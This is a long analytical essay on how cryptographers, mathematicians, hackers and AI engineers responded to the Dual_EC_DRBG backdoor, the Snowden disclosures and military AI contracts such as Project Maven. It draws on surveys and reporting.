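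NIST had four cryptographers when it approved the standard. In a note on an internal draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from someone with the right mathematics, perhaps "one of the NSA guys". Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the generator and found none. It did not ask whether someone could have corrupted it. The four cryptographers were badly placed to ask because they depended on the NSA's expertise, but the question required no expertise beyond what Ferguson had already supplied.

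Outside researchers also objected to the quality of the output. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the numbers had a bias, a slight departure from true randomness. Two cryptographers in Eindhoven strengthened the result in May. The obvious fix, outputting far fewer bits per step, would also have closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet described publicly. NIST published the standard in June without removing the bias.

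In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack publicly in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a short talk at the field's main American conference. They noted that the standard did not explain the origin of Q, but they did not accuse the NSA of anything. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier published *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* on Schneier on Security and advised readers never to use the generator. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret numbers, and it kept the standard.

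Cryptographers therefore had good technical grounds for suspicion six years before the leaks. This seems to have done NIST little harm. In the same month as Schneier's article, NIST opened a contest for a new hash function, a tool that detects tampering with data. Kostyuk and Landau report that the contest won praise similar to that for the Advanced Encryption Standard. Experts assumed nobody would use a generator thousands of times slower than its rivals.

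Dual_EC_DRBG was more widely used than cryptographers had assumed. Dozens of commercial libraries offered it, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default, and that the company's business staff had made the decision without its technologists.

### September 2013, and a changed lock

On 5 September 2013, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on documents from Edward Snowden that described an NSA effort to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. One memo called getting the generator adopted "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues write that specialists were shocked less by the backdoor than by learning that the agency had an organised programme for weakening standards.

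Nobody outside the agency has seen d, so the case for a backdoor rests on the mathematics, the emails and the memos. George's innocent explanation is that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, that he expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and that he told the standard's authors to let others use their own points. This partly matches what the NSA told the ANSI group, but it doesn't explain why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it paid RSA Security to spread a generator supposedly meant only for the NSA.

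If the agency did plant the backdoor, its motive is easy to understand. Foreign encryption was improving, and a backdoor that needs a secret number looks safer for Americans than an ordinary flaw, because criminals and rival agencies can't use it.

Juniper's routers showed the weakness in that reasoning. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in the operating system of its NetScreen routers, which carry private connections for organisations, apparently because the Department of Defense wanted it. In 2012, according to Bloomberg reporting that Kostyuk and Landau cite, hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the generator's parameters in Juniper's software. An intruder who replaces Q with one made from a number they chose knows the matching d, so the hackers could use the existing backdoor without the NSA's secret. The attribution to China rests on a single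 outlet's reporting, but the technical point holds whoever did it.

### What cryptographers said

In January 2014 more than fifty prominent American security researchers signed a letter against the NSA's mass surveillance and its attempts to weaken encryption. Matthew Green, an academic cryptographer, explained the letter in *A letter from US security researchers*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering. He wrote that until 2013 many colleagues had felt some respect for the agency and dismissed talk of backdoors in standards as conspiracy theories: "We thought nobody would be that foolish. We were wrong." Green, like Edward Felten in 2013, described distrust of the agency's intentions, and he concluded that the NSA had destroyed the trust it depended on.

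Green was recalling earlier opinion after the event, but his account fits the record of 2007, when a published attack and a prominent article did not stop people from working with NIST.

Cryptographers also doubted NIST. In February 2014, when it published draft procedures for developing standards, Bernstein criticised the "reckless pace" of its work and suspected that it still had a private channel with the NSA. Ronald Rivest, who sat on an outside review panel, wanted NIST to rely much less on the NSA and to put all its communications with the NSA about standards on the public record. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognise sabotage.

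Even Ferguson, whose warning NIST had disregarded, sent comments. He and the other commenters were working unpaid to improve NIST's procedures, which suggests they had not given up on the institution. Steve Lipner, a computer-security veteran who had long served on a federal advisory board, regarded the affair as something "that happened" to NIST.

### What NIST changed

NIST reopened the standard for comment five days after the newspaper reports, and that month it advised everyone to stop using the generator. NIST withdrew its approval in April 2014. A panel of outside experts then reviewed how the failure happened, and NIST published its final procedures in 2016. The changes Kostyuk and Landau describe match particular failures fairly closely.

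| What had gone wrong | What NIST did |
|---|---|
| Warnings about Q stayed in private emails | It accepts contributions to standards only in writing |
| The standard named two NIST employees as authors and did not mention the NSA | It credits any agency that helps to design a standard |
| Four cryptographers deferred to the NSA | It more than tripled their number by 2019 and hosts five or six guest researchers a year |

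Some of the guest cryptographers come from abroad, funded by their own governments, and see how NIST works from the inside. The budget of the division that does this work also rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. Better staffing affects NIST's competence, and the written record makes it harder for another agency to slip something past NIST.

The reforms have limits. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and it can forbid NIST to name the NSA employees involved. Both agencies normally review freedom-of-information requests about their joint work. NIST also can't use a rule about written submissions to prove that nobody made a phone call, so it can't fully answer Bernstein's suspicion of a private channel.

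### 82 entries for NIST, and a refusal for the NSA

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break most of the public-key encryption now in use. In April 2015 NIST held a workshop on replacements, which leading cryptographers from around the world attended. When NIST later asked for algorithms, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries on six continents, compared with 15 for the Advanced Encryption Standard contest.

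The comparison makes NIST look somewhat better than it should. The field had grown over those two decades, and entrants had more ways to succeed because NIST wanted several kinds of algorithm and was willing to approve more than one. Still, an entry takes expert work and rivals publicly attack the design, so a boycott by cryptographers would have shown up in the number of entries.

Kostyuk and Landau report, though, that some participants did not consider NIST trustworthy. One senior cryptographer from Asia told them that a practical reason to take part is that people all over the world use the algorithms NIST chooses. An open contest, like the earlier one, also requires little trust from its entrants.

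The NSA met much stronger resistance at ISO, where it wanted two ciphers it had designed, Simon and Speck, to become international standards. Techdirt's *NSA-Developed Crypto Technology No Longer Trusted For Use In Global Standards* quotes Reuters' 2017 reporting, which drew on interviews with delegates and their emails. Experts from countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, Japan and Israel, worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, conceded that after Dual_EC_DRBG trust in US government participants in standards work "is now non-existent".

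That was probably too sweeping, given the 82 entries that went to a different US government agency. The delegates also had complaints unrelated to 2013. The designers had not published in peer-reviewed journals, industry had not adopted the ciphers, and some delegates saw no need for them. But ISO eventually rejected what remained of the proposal, which Kostyuk and Landau attribute to the NSA's continued refusal to explain its security reasoning.

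The NSA had been just as silent about the lookup tables in the Data Encryption Standard, which turned out to be sound. Simon and Speck may be sound too, and no one has shown otherwise, but by 2017 the delegates no longer gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

### Reform, or nowhere else to go?

Kostyuk and Landau attribute NIST's recovery to its prompt reforms, the goodwill left over from earlier contests, and the lack of any other body able to do the job. They rely heavily on interviews with NIST staff, people in industry, and academics, including Bernstein and Lange. Landau had served on a federal board that advised NIST and had commented on its draft procedures, so she knew the institution unusually well but may have been inclined to judge its record favorably.

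The timing fits their view of the reforms reasonably well. By the 2015 workshop, NIST had withdrawn the generator, gone through the outside review and published its draft rules, but not the final ones. The people who attended were therefore acting partly on promises, and goodwill probably mattered most at that point. The submissions came after the final rules. At ISO, the NSA asked many of the same experts to approve its designs without explaining them, and it failed. The comparison is rough, since NIST was running a contest among other people's algorithms while the NSA was promoting its own.

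The argument about alternatives to NIST is also strong, at least as of its publication in 2022. Cryptographers would not accept standards from China or Russia, whose states conduct surveillance without much legal restraint. Europe has excellent cryptographers, but its governments treat encryption as a matter of national security, which EU treaties leave to the member states. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent its early years in Crete, far from most of the people it needed. According to senior European cryptographers, Germany, France and Britain opposed any joint European standards effort. Japan has a national programme, but few companies outside Japan use its ciphers. A large firm could pay for a contest, but rivals would doubt its fairness. US agencies must often buy products that follow NIST standards, so the winner of a NIST contest also starts with a market.

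If people stayed with NIST only because they had no alternative, we would expect them to leave when they had one. They had one for the elliptic curves used in secure web traffic. NIST recommended curves that the NSA had generated in the 1990s, and after the 2013 disclosures some cryptographers began to suspect these too. Bernstein had published a rival, Curve25519, with working software in 2005. In 2015 an internet research group asked for proposals for new curves, and Google adopted Bernstein's without waiting for the group or consulting NIST. Microsoft's product teams then adopted it too, against the proposal of the company's own researchers.

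Kostyuk and Landau attribute Google's apparent exit from NIST mainly to speed, since NIST typically took a decade over standards for software. Suspicion made standards bodies willing to reconsider the old curves, and they probably adopted a substitute because a fast, finished one was available. The case suggests that cryptographers stayed with NIST for the larger task of quantum-resistant encryption because they had no alternative. It doesn't show that they would have taken part if NIST had refused to reform. Hardly anyone bought Clipper chips after NIST overrode the objections to them.

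### Where the curve seeds came from

Suspicion of NIST's curves outlasted suspicion of its procedures. Each curve comes from a 160-bit seed, which a public procedure scrambles to fix the curve's shape. Anyone can check that a seed leads to its curve, but until 2026 nobody could say why the NSA had picked those seeds. The agency might have tried huge numbers of them until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. These seeds are separate from the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, as Schneier noted in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier on Security, 2023).

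Most specialists found the theory unlikely. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the whole field would have had to miss such a weakness for more than fifteen years. They also noted that the NSA's defensive branch had produced the curves while it was pushing for strong encryption. But in 2017 Bernstein and Lange described to them how the agency could have created such a weakness, given enough freedom to choose among seeds.

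The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available story, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas had scrambled a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words. In 2023 cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, partly because speculation about the seeds was damaging confidence in sound systems.

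A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, claimed the bounty in October 2026. The joke sentence was a false memory. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the NSA had started an ordinary random-number function from the computer's clock and tried each 20-byte result in turn until one gave a valid curve. The most widely used curve, P-256, comes from a run started at 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997, and the curve's seed was the 1,842nd the program tried. Valsorda rewrote the procedure independently and got the same seeds.

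This leaves very little room for manipulation. If the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, it would have had about a billion possibilities, or 2^30, because two years contain about 63 million seconds. The method that Bernstein and Lange had described used 2^70, about a trillion times as many.

The program produced about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. For P-256, the agency skipped one valid seed, the 876th, before reaching the one it used. Valsorda suspects either a bug in calculations that were very demanding at the time or an unrecorded step. The allowance of 16 seeds is large enough to cover the skipped seeds.

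The NSA could have ended this argument by publishing its method, if anyone there still knew it. Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted the curves, so the answer will mainly change the minds of the minority who didn't. Valsorda now recommends NIST's curves over Bernstein's, although quantum-resistant algorithms are about to replace both.

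## Did the Snowden disclosures turn mathematicians and hackers away from the NSA?

Most mathematicians and independent security researchers had no professional grievance like that of cryptographers, who had learned that the NSA had apparently sabotaged a standard in their field. In 2013 they learned, along with everyone else, that the NSA was collecting records of ordinary people's communications on an enormous scale. Many were angry, but there is little evidence that many stopped working with the agency.

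### What the documents showed

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. This metadata showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The next day The Guardian and The Washington Post described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails, chats and files from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. PRISM's targets had to be foreigners outside the United States, but the agency also obtained Americans' messages to them.

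Judges on a special court had approved both programmes. Officials said the phone records let them trace a terrorist suspect's contacts inside the country. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in 2014 that it knew of no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, but it judged PRISM valuable.

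### The argument in the Notices

The American Mathematical Society (AMS) printed NSA job advertisements in its journal, the Notices, and appointed the panel that ranked the agency's grant applications. In the December 2013 Notices, Alexander Beilinson, a University of Chicago mathematician who grew up in the Soviet Union, called on the society to sever all ties with the NSA. Leinster (2013), in *Severing Ties with the NSA*, quotes Beilinson's hope of making the agency "socially unacceptable", as working for the KGB had been for many people in his youth.

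Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh followed with an article explaining the backdoored random-number standard to mathematicians. He also sought volunteers for an exhibit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was planning for the big mathematics meeting in January 2014. According to Benton's *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues To Refuse To Work For The NSA*, the NSA recruited at the same meeting, which took place 22 minutes from its headquarters. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, suggested steps a boycott might involve, from refusing NSA jobs to having mathematical societies expel members who worked for "agencies of mass surveillance" (Boing Boing, 2014).

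In *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (Notices of the AMS, 2014), Keith Devlin of Stanford University describes his work on an intelligence research project, funded by the Defense Department from 2002 to 2006, on finding useful signals in huge amounts of data. He concluded that collecting everything was a poor way to catch terrorists because it adds far more noise than signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting attacks, and a computer search spots 99% of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in 300 would be a plotter.

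Devlin felt "intense betrayal", said he would not work with the intelligence services again, and urged other mathematicians to do the same. His last military project had ended in 2011, so he was giving up future work rather than a current contract.

The editors tried hard to find someone to defend the NSA but at first found no one, perhaps partly because the law restricts what some insiders can say. The people who eventually defended it had spent their careers there. Richard George, the retired official who had challenged critics to demonstrate the backdoor, wrote that his colleagues "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights". Michael Wertheimer, who had recently been the agency's director of research, wrote three pages, mostly on the backdoored standard. *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA* (Leinster, 2015) pointed out that Wertheimer never denied that the agency had put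 a backdoor in the standard. Leinster accepted that many NSA mathematicians saw themselves as honourable but thought this proved almost nothing, since nearly everyone sees themselves that way.

David Vogan, the society's president until early 2015, found little support for a break with the NSA, though the Notices gave the impression that American mathematicians were close to one. He was outraged himself, and compared the suspected sabotage of encryption to falsifying medical research for profit. But he told Bohannon that his meeting with one of the society's governing committees was "terrible". Hardly anyone there wanted to make a public statement about the NSA's ethics, let alone cut ties, and Vogan thought most ordinary members felt the same way.

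The American Mathematical Society (AMS) took no action after the disclosures. Leinster (2015) complained in *More on the AMS and NSA* that by June 2015 its leaders had still not publicly explained why they worked with the NSA, and that the April issue of the society's *Notices* had carried another of the agency's advertisements. Korman and Tong (2016), in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians*, called the profession's response "largely uninvolved".

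### What happened to the grants

The NSA received 304 research proposals in 2014 and funded 45, according to NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014). If the deadline was in mid-October 2013, as it has been in October more recently for conference proposals, the applicants had known about the phone records for four months but had not yet read Beilinson's letter. The summary gives no earlier count, so it doesn't show whether applications had fallen. A boycott might not have changed the number of grants either, since the agency could still have funded 45 projects with half as many applicants. Sixteen researchers turned down the money, but only because they had won other federal grants and the NSA did not allow both.

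One critic of the NSA kept his funding from the agency. Writing as Stefan on Leinster's blog in 2015, he said he had put a pointed comment about the agency in the acknowledgements of a paper it had supported. He was apparently Stefan Forcey, who had published a critical opinion piece in the Notices. A count like Bohannon's, of papers that acknowledge NSA money, would include that paper as ordinary cooperation. Bohannon's count also stops in 2013, so it does not cover a full year after the leaks.

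The agency itself then stopped the grants. *NSA Axes Math Grants* (Leinster, 2016) reported that the NSA would fund no new proposals in the fiscal year starting in October 2016. The programme had already been cut before 2015. The mathematician John Baez wondered whether the NSA was sick of the bad publicity, and Leinster replied that it would never admit it. The agency has blamed its budget ever since. Britain's equivalent, GCHQ, was expanding its mathematics grants at the time, although Snowden's documents had exposed its surveillance too. With the research grants gone, the number of applications for sabbaticals at the NSA would be the best remaining measure of mathematicians' willingness to work with it, if the agency published that number.

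### A time-out in Las Vegas

Hackers objected much more visibly. In 2012, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave the keynote at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and the agency handed out job applications at a kiosk there, according to The Washington Times (2013). On 10 July 2013, the convention's founder, Jeff Moss, who also advised the government, posted a message titled "Feds, We Need Some Time Apart" (Krebs on Security, 2013).

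Moss's request was milder than it sounded. Officials who were due to speak could still come, and he only asked the others not to mingle (AFP, *US spies not wanted at infamous hacker meet*, 2013). People paid $180 in cash at the door, so the organisers would have struggled to keep out an official who ignored the request.

Alexander spoke that week at Black Hat, a more expensive conference for security professionals, and the audience received him well apart from a few hecklers. Dawn's *NSA revelations could hurt collaboration with 'betrayed' hackers* (2013) describes a poll at an exhibitor's stand there on whether Snowden was a villain or a hero. Each answer got 138 votes.

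Individual researchers reacted differently to the Snowden disclosures. HD Moore, an executive at a security company, said many people felt betrayed, but he would go on briefing the NSA about software flaws. Alex Stamos, who had willingly briefed the NSA and the FBI, now wanted their questions in writing and a lawyer at any meeting. Charlie Miller, who used to hack for the NSA, was the only one of the three to refuse outright, saying he wouldn't work there any more.

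Hackers also objected to how aggressively prosecutors were using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Aaron Swartz, an internet activist facing charges under it, had killed himself that January. Prominent academics signed a letter, circulated at DEF CON, arguing that the law was discouraging research in the public interest and noting that researchers had found important flaws in voting machines and medical devices without permission.

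Moss's time-out did not last. Alejandro Mayorkas, then deputy secretary of homeland security, spoke at DEF CON in 2015, and Rob Joyce, one of the NSA's most senior cybersecurity officials, spoke there in 2018.

### Did people still apply for jobs?

The evidence on recruitment comes mostly from people with a reason to sound confident. In *The Snowden Effect* (Nextgov, 2014), private recruiters said that no candidate had mentioned Snowden as a concern. The CIA said that more than 80,000 people had applied to it in 2013, more than in 2012, but it would not give the 2012 figure, and the first five months of 2013 came before the leaks. Admiral Michael Rogers, Alexander's successor at the NSA, admitted that the leaks had some effect on hiring, but said it was generally not enough to stop the agency from recruiting the right people. In November 2014 he told an audience at Stanford that the biggest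 challenge was "getting people in the door in this environment".

The NSA was still planning to hire more than 1,000 people in the year from September 2014, according to a notice on the website of Indiana University of Pennsylvania (IUP, 2014). In late 2015 Samuelsohn (2015) wrote that the government was losing ground in hiring cyber specialists but that the NSA "isn't doing too badly". Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins told GBH (2015) that between one or two and about six of the university's students joined the agency each year, so a bad year at one university would prove little. A young mathematician whom NPR (2015) identified only as Alyssa joined just as the documents were coming out. She wrestled with the decision, and her mother complained about the pay.

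The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015, and attributed the departures to better-paid private jobs, low morale and an unpopular reorganisation. If the Snowden disclosures had been the main cause, people would probably have left sooner. In 2023 the agency set out to hire more than 3,000 people, one of the largest recruitment drives in its history. An agency struggling to find willing recruits would be unlikely to set such a high target, although the target doesn't show how many people applied.

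### Carnegie Mellon and the Tor network

Tor is free software that hides who is communicating with whom online. It sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays, each of which can identify only its neighbours in the chain. From January to July 2014, somebody ran about 115 relays that secretly worked together. When a user looked up a hidden service, a website reachable only through Tor, the request might reach one of these relays, which encoded the site's name in its reply as a pattern of signals. If the user's first relay also belonged to the group, it could read the pattern and link the site to the user's internet address, which it could already see.

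The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the Tor anonymity software, suspected two researchers of attacking its network. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds. They had been due to explain at the Black Hat conference how to unmask Tor users cheaply, but the conference cancelled the talk at the request of the university's lawyers. In November 2015 the Tor Project alleged that the FBI had paid the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university said it complied with subpoenas and received no money for complying. Three months later, in the case of a man accused of helping to run the online drug market Silk Road 2.0, a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the institute had found the man's IP address during research funded by the Defense Department, and that investigators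 had obtained it with a subpoena.

Nobody has proved the payment. The subpoena alone was troubling for researchers, because it meant that police could obtain data collected in a study even if the researchers didn't want to cooperate. Investigators had a legitimate target, but the attack could also expose people who were looking up hidden services for lawful reasons. The institute had a lot of trust to lose, since it also houses a centre that takes reports of software flaws from outside researchers and passes them to the software's makers.

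The Tor Project responded by publishing guidelines for ethical research on its network and, in 2016, setting up a board to advise researchers on safety. The project wanted academics to keep studying Tor, but on stricter terms. It is unknown whether anyone stopped reporting flaws to Carnegie Mellon's centre.

### Why most people stayed

Some mathematicians depended on the NSA. Its grants were small, but it hired their students, and few other employers wanted pure mathematics as much. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who has sworn not to take NSA money, gave a harsher explanation for his colleagues' silence in a remark reprinted by Scientific American: "Most have never met a funding source they do not like." Security specialists could find other work more easily, so they risked less by speaking out. But dependence can't explain why Moore, who had a good job in industry, kept briefing the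 NSA.

How close the harm came to their own work probably mattered more. Leinster conceded that mass surveillance seemed to rely more on engineering and computer science than on mathematics, and that mathematicians were most directly involved in the backdoored standard. Hackers look for flaws, so the NSA's practice of keeping some for its own use directly affected their work. Moss and Stamos complained that the government put too much emphasis on attack.

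People also disagreed about what the NSA was for. Those who had joined for the puzzles had as much reason to stay after 2013 as before, but the disclosures were harder for those who had joined for the mission. One mathematician had felt morally obliged to help after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had repeatedly set aside his university research to work for the agency. He told Bohannon that the leaks had unsettled him because the ethics of the agency's mission mattered a great deal to people like him.

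Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who had worked on cryptography for decades, made the best case for continuing to work with the NSA. He thought much of the surveillance was unnecessary and harmful, and he called the weakening of security standards inexcusable. But he did not consider the NSA a rogue organisation, because nearly all the responsible officials had supported what it did, even if it had often won their support by obscuring the facts and playing on fear. He thought the country still needed someone to spy on hostile powers and protect its own systems, so he wanted tighter oversight and did not discourage his students from applying for jobs at the agency. Mike Shulman, another mathematician, argued in the comments on Leinster's blog that making such careers socially unacceptable would punish people who were defending free societies. Leinster answered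 that the AMS could not be neutral, because continuing to cooperate was also a political statement.

The law changed without a boycott. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it the following month. That fits Odlyzko's view that the remedy was better oversight. But both acted after a contractor leaked the documents, and outside researchers like Devlin, who had worked on intelligence projects for years, had not known what the agency was doing.

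## Did the Project Maven protest mean that AI engineers refuse military work?

Mathematicians and hackers could each decide whether to go on dealing with the NSA, but engineers at a large technology company may find that their employer has already decided for them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company gave it up. In surveys from around that time, most of the American AI specialists who answered were neutral or favourable towards military work, although many people took the protest as a sign that Silicon Valley would refuse it. The objections were mainly to particular uses, above all letting software kill without supervision.

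### A contract for drone video

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would pick out objects such as vehicles, so that analysts knew where to look. Google won an 18-month contract to help but did not announce it. Employees argued about the project on an internal mailing list, and in March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo made Google's role public. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. The objectors worried that finding a vehicle is the first step in bombing it, and that Google would have little say in what happened next.

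Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Their letter had more than 3,000 signatures by early April 2018 and eventually about 4,000, and at least 12 people resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in 20 signed. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which lapsed in March 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of government work, took over the project.

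Google also published AI principles that June, at the height of the protest. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

### Protests that failed

In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the bid by saying that the people who defend the country need the company's support, and that taking part would let the company join the debate about responsible use. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. It also kept a contract for army augmented-reality headsets that some employees opposed in 2019. At Amazon, employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Bezos publicly defended military contracts, saying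 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

Google became less tolerant of protest too. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The contract supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and the company dismissed about 50 people. Google said all of them were directly involved in disrupting work, but some denied this.

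In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". By March 2026 the company was supplying the Pentagon's three million staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, on unclassified networks.

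A new round of protest began in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic got into a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter had about 225 signatures at first, according to The Decoder, and nearly 900 by March, according to Fortune (2026).

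In April more than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to turn down all classified work. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see what the military did with its models. Google signed a classified contract within days. The contract allows any lawful government purpose. It also states that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow this restriction. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

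Some people left their jobs. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* reports that René Mayrhofer, a senior security engineer and self-described pacifist, left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried for months to stop the contract, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

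Two more DeepMind employees left in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews, reports that Andreas Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for safe military use, while Sofia Liguori no longer trusted the company to keep to its stated values. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and protects staff who raise concerns. These people distrusted their employer as well as the Pentagon, whereas in 2018 Google had at least acted on the protesters' objections.

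### Who answered the surveys

Resignations and letters come from people with strong views, so researchers had to use surveys to learn what everyone else thought. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) is the best-known of these surveys. In spring 2020, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies. Only 160 replied, and 140 answered the main question, which asked how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. Of those, 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

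With 140 answers, chance alone could move each of those figures by about eight points either way. The people who did not answer are a much bigger worry. If half of them felt negative, the true share of opponents would be about 49%, twice the published figure. CSET partly checked for this problem by removing the references to defence and national security from some invitations. The response rate hardly changed, so the topic itself probably wasn't putting many people off.

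RAND, a non-profit research institute, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked for defence contractors or large Silicon Valley companies, or had graduated from leading computer-science departments. The response rate was 1.1%. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* shows that the Pentagon paid for the study. Ryseff's recruitment plan, in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, explains that protests at technology companies had prompted the research. RAND concluded that there did not appear to be an unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. This conclusion suited the Pentagon, but the study also recorded answers that were unfavourable to it.

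The third survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, produced the trust scores for the NSA, the FBI and the CIA. In autumn 2019, it collected answers from 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those invited, and many of them worked outside the United States. US-based researchers gave the US military 0.73 out of 3 for trust to shape AI in the public interest, less than half the American public's 1.56. The survey's respondents were more academic than CSET's and more hostile to military work, which is one reason not to read either result as the opinion of AI engineers in general.

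### Weather forecasts and weapons

In all three surveys, answers depended heavily on how the work would be used. The surveys measured different things, so the figures in the table can be compared only within each survey.

| Survey | Use of AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it |
| Aiken and colleagues | The same, with allies, for global disaster relief | 81% willing |
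| Aiken and colleagues | Headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle | 42% willing |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed to researchers doing it |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
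| RAND | Lethal force without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

The CSET figures come from an experiment in which each person read one randomly chosen description of a contract that their employer might bid for. Differences between the groups should therefore come from the descriptions. The groups were very small, and the 42% is eight people out of 19, so one different answer would have moved it by five points. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects is still too wide to attribute to chance.

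Nearly 90% of the engineers RAND surveyed thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression, according to Executive Gov (2022), but at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. In CSET's survey, the most common reason respondents gave against Pentagon work was fear of causing harm. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but two-thirds of CSET's respondents knew nothing about them, and over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to do such work.

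People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive, either because contact reassured them or because those who disapproved had avoided such jobs. Almost 20% of the contractors' engineers in the RAND survey had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2% of those in Silicon Valley. CSET also asked 67 people to rate government agencies. A majority viewed NIST favourably, while ratings of the NSA were slightly unfavourable on balance, a split similar to the one among cryptographers after the backdoored standard.

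Discomfort with military work does not mean an engineer would resign over it. CSET has pointed out that RAND asked about comfort, while CSET's own survey asked what people would be willing to work on. Even answers about willingness only predict what people would do. In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That looks high next to the dozen or so who left over Maven, though Maven did not fire weapons, and threatening to resign is much easier than doing it. In the CSET experiment, respondents usually chose to avoid working on a battlefield contract themselves, and very few chose public protest or resignation.

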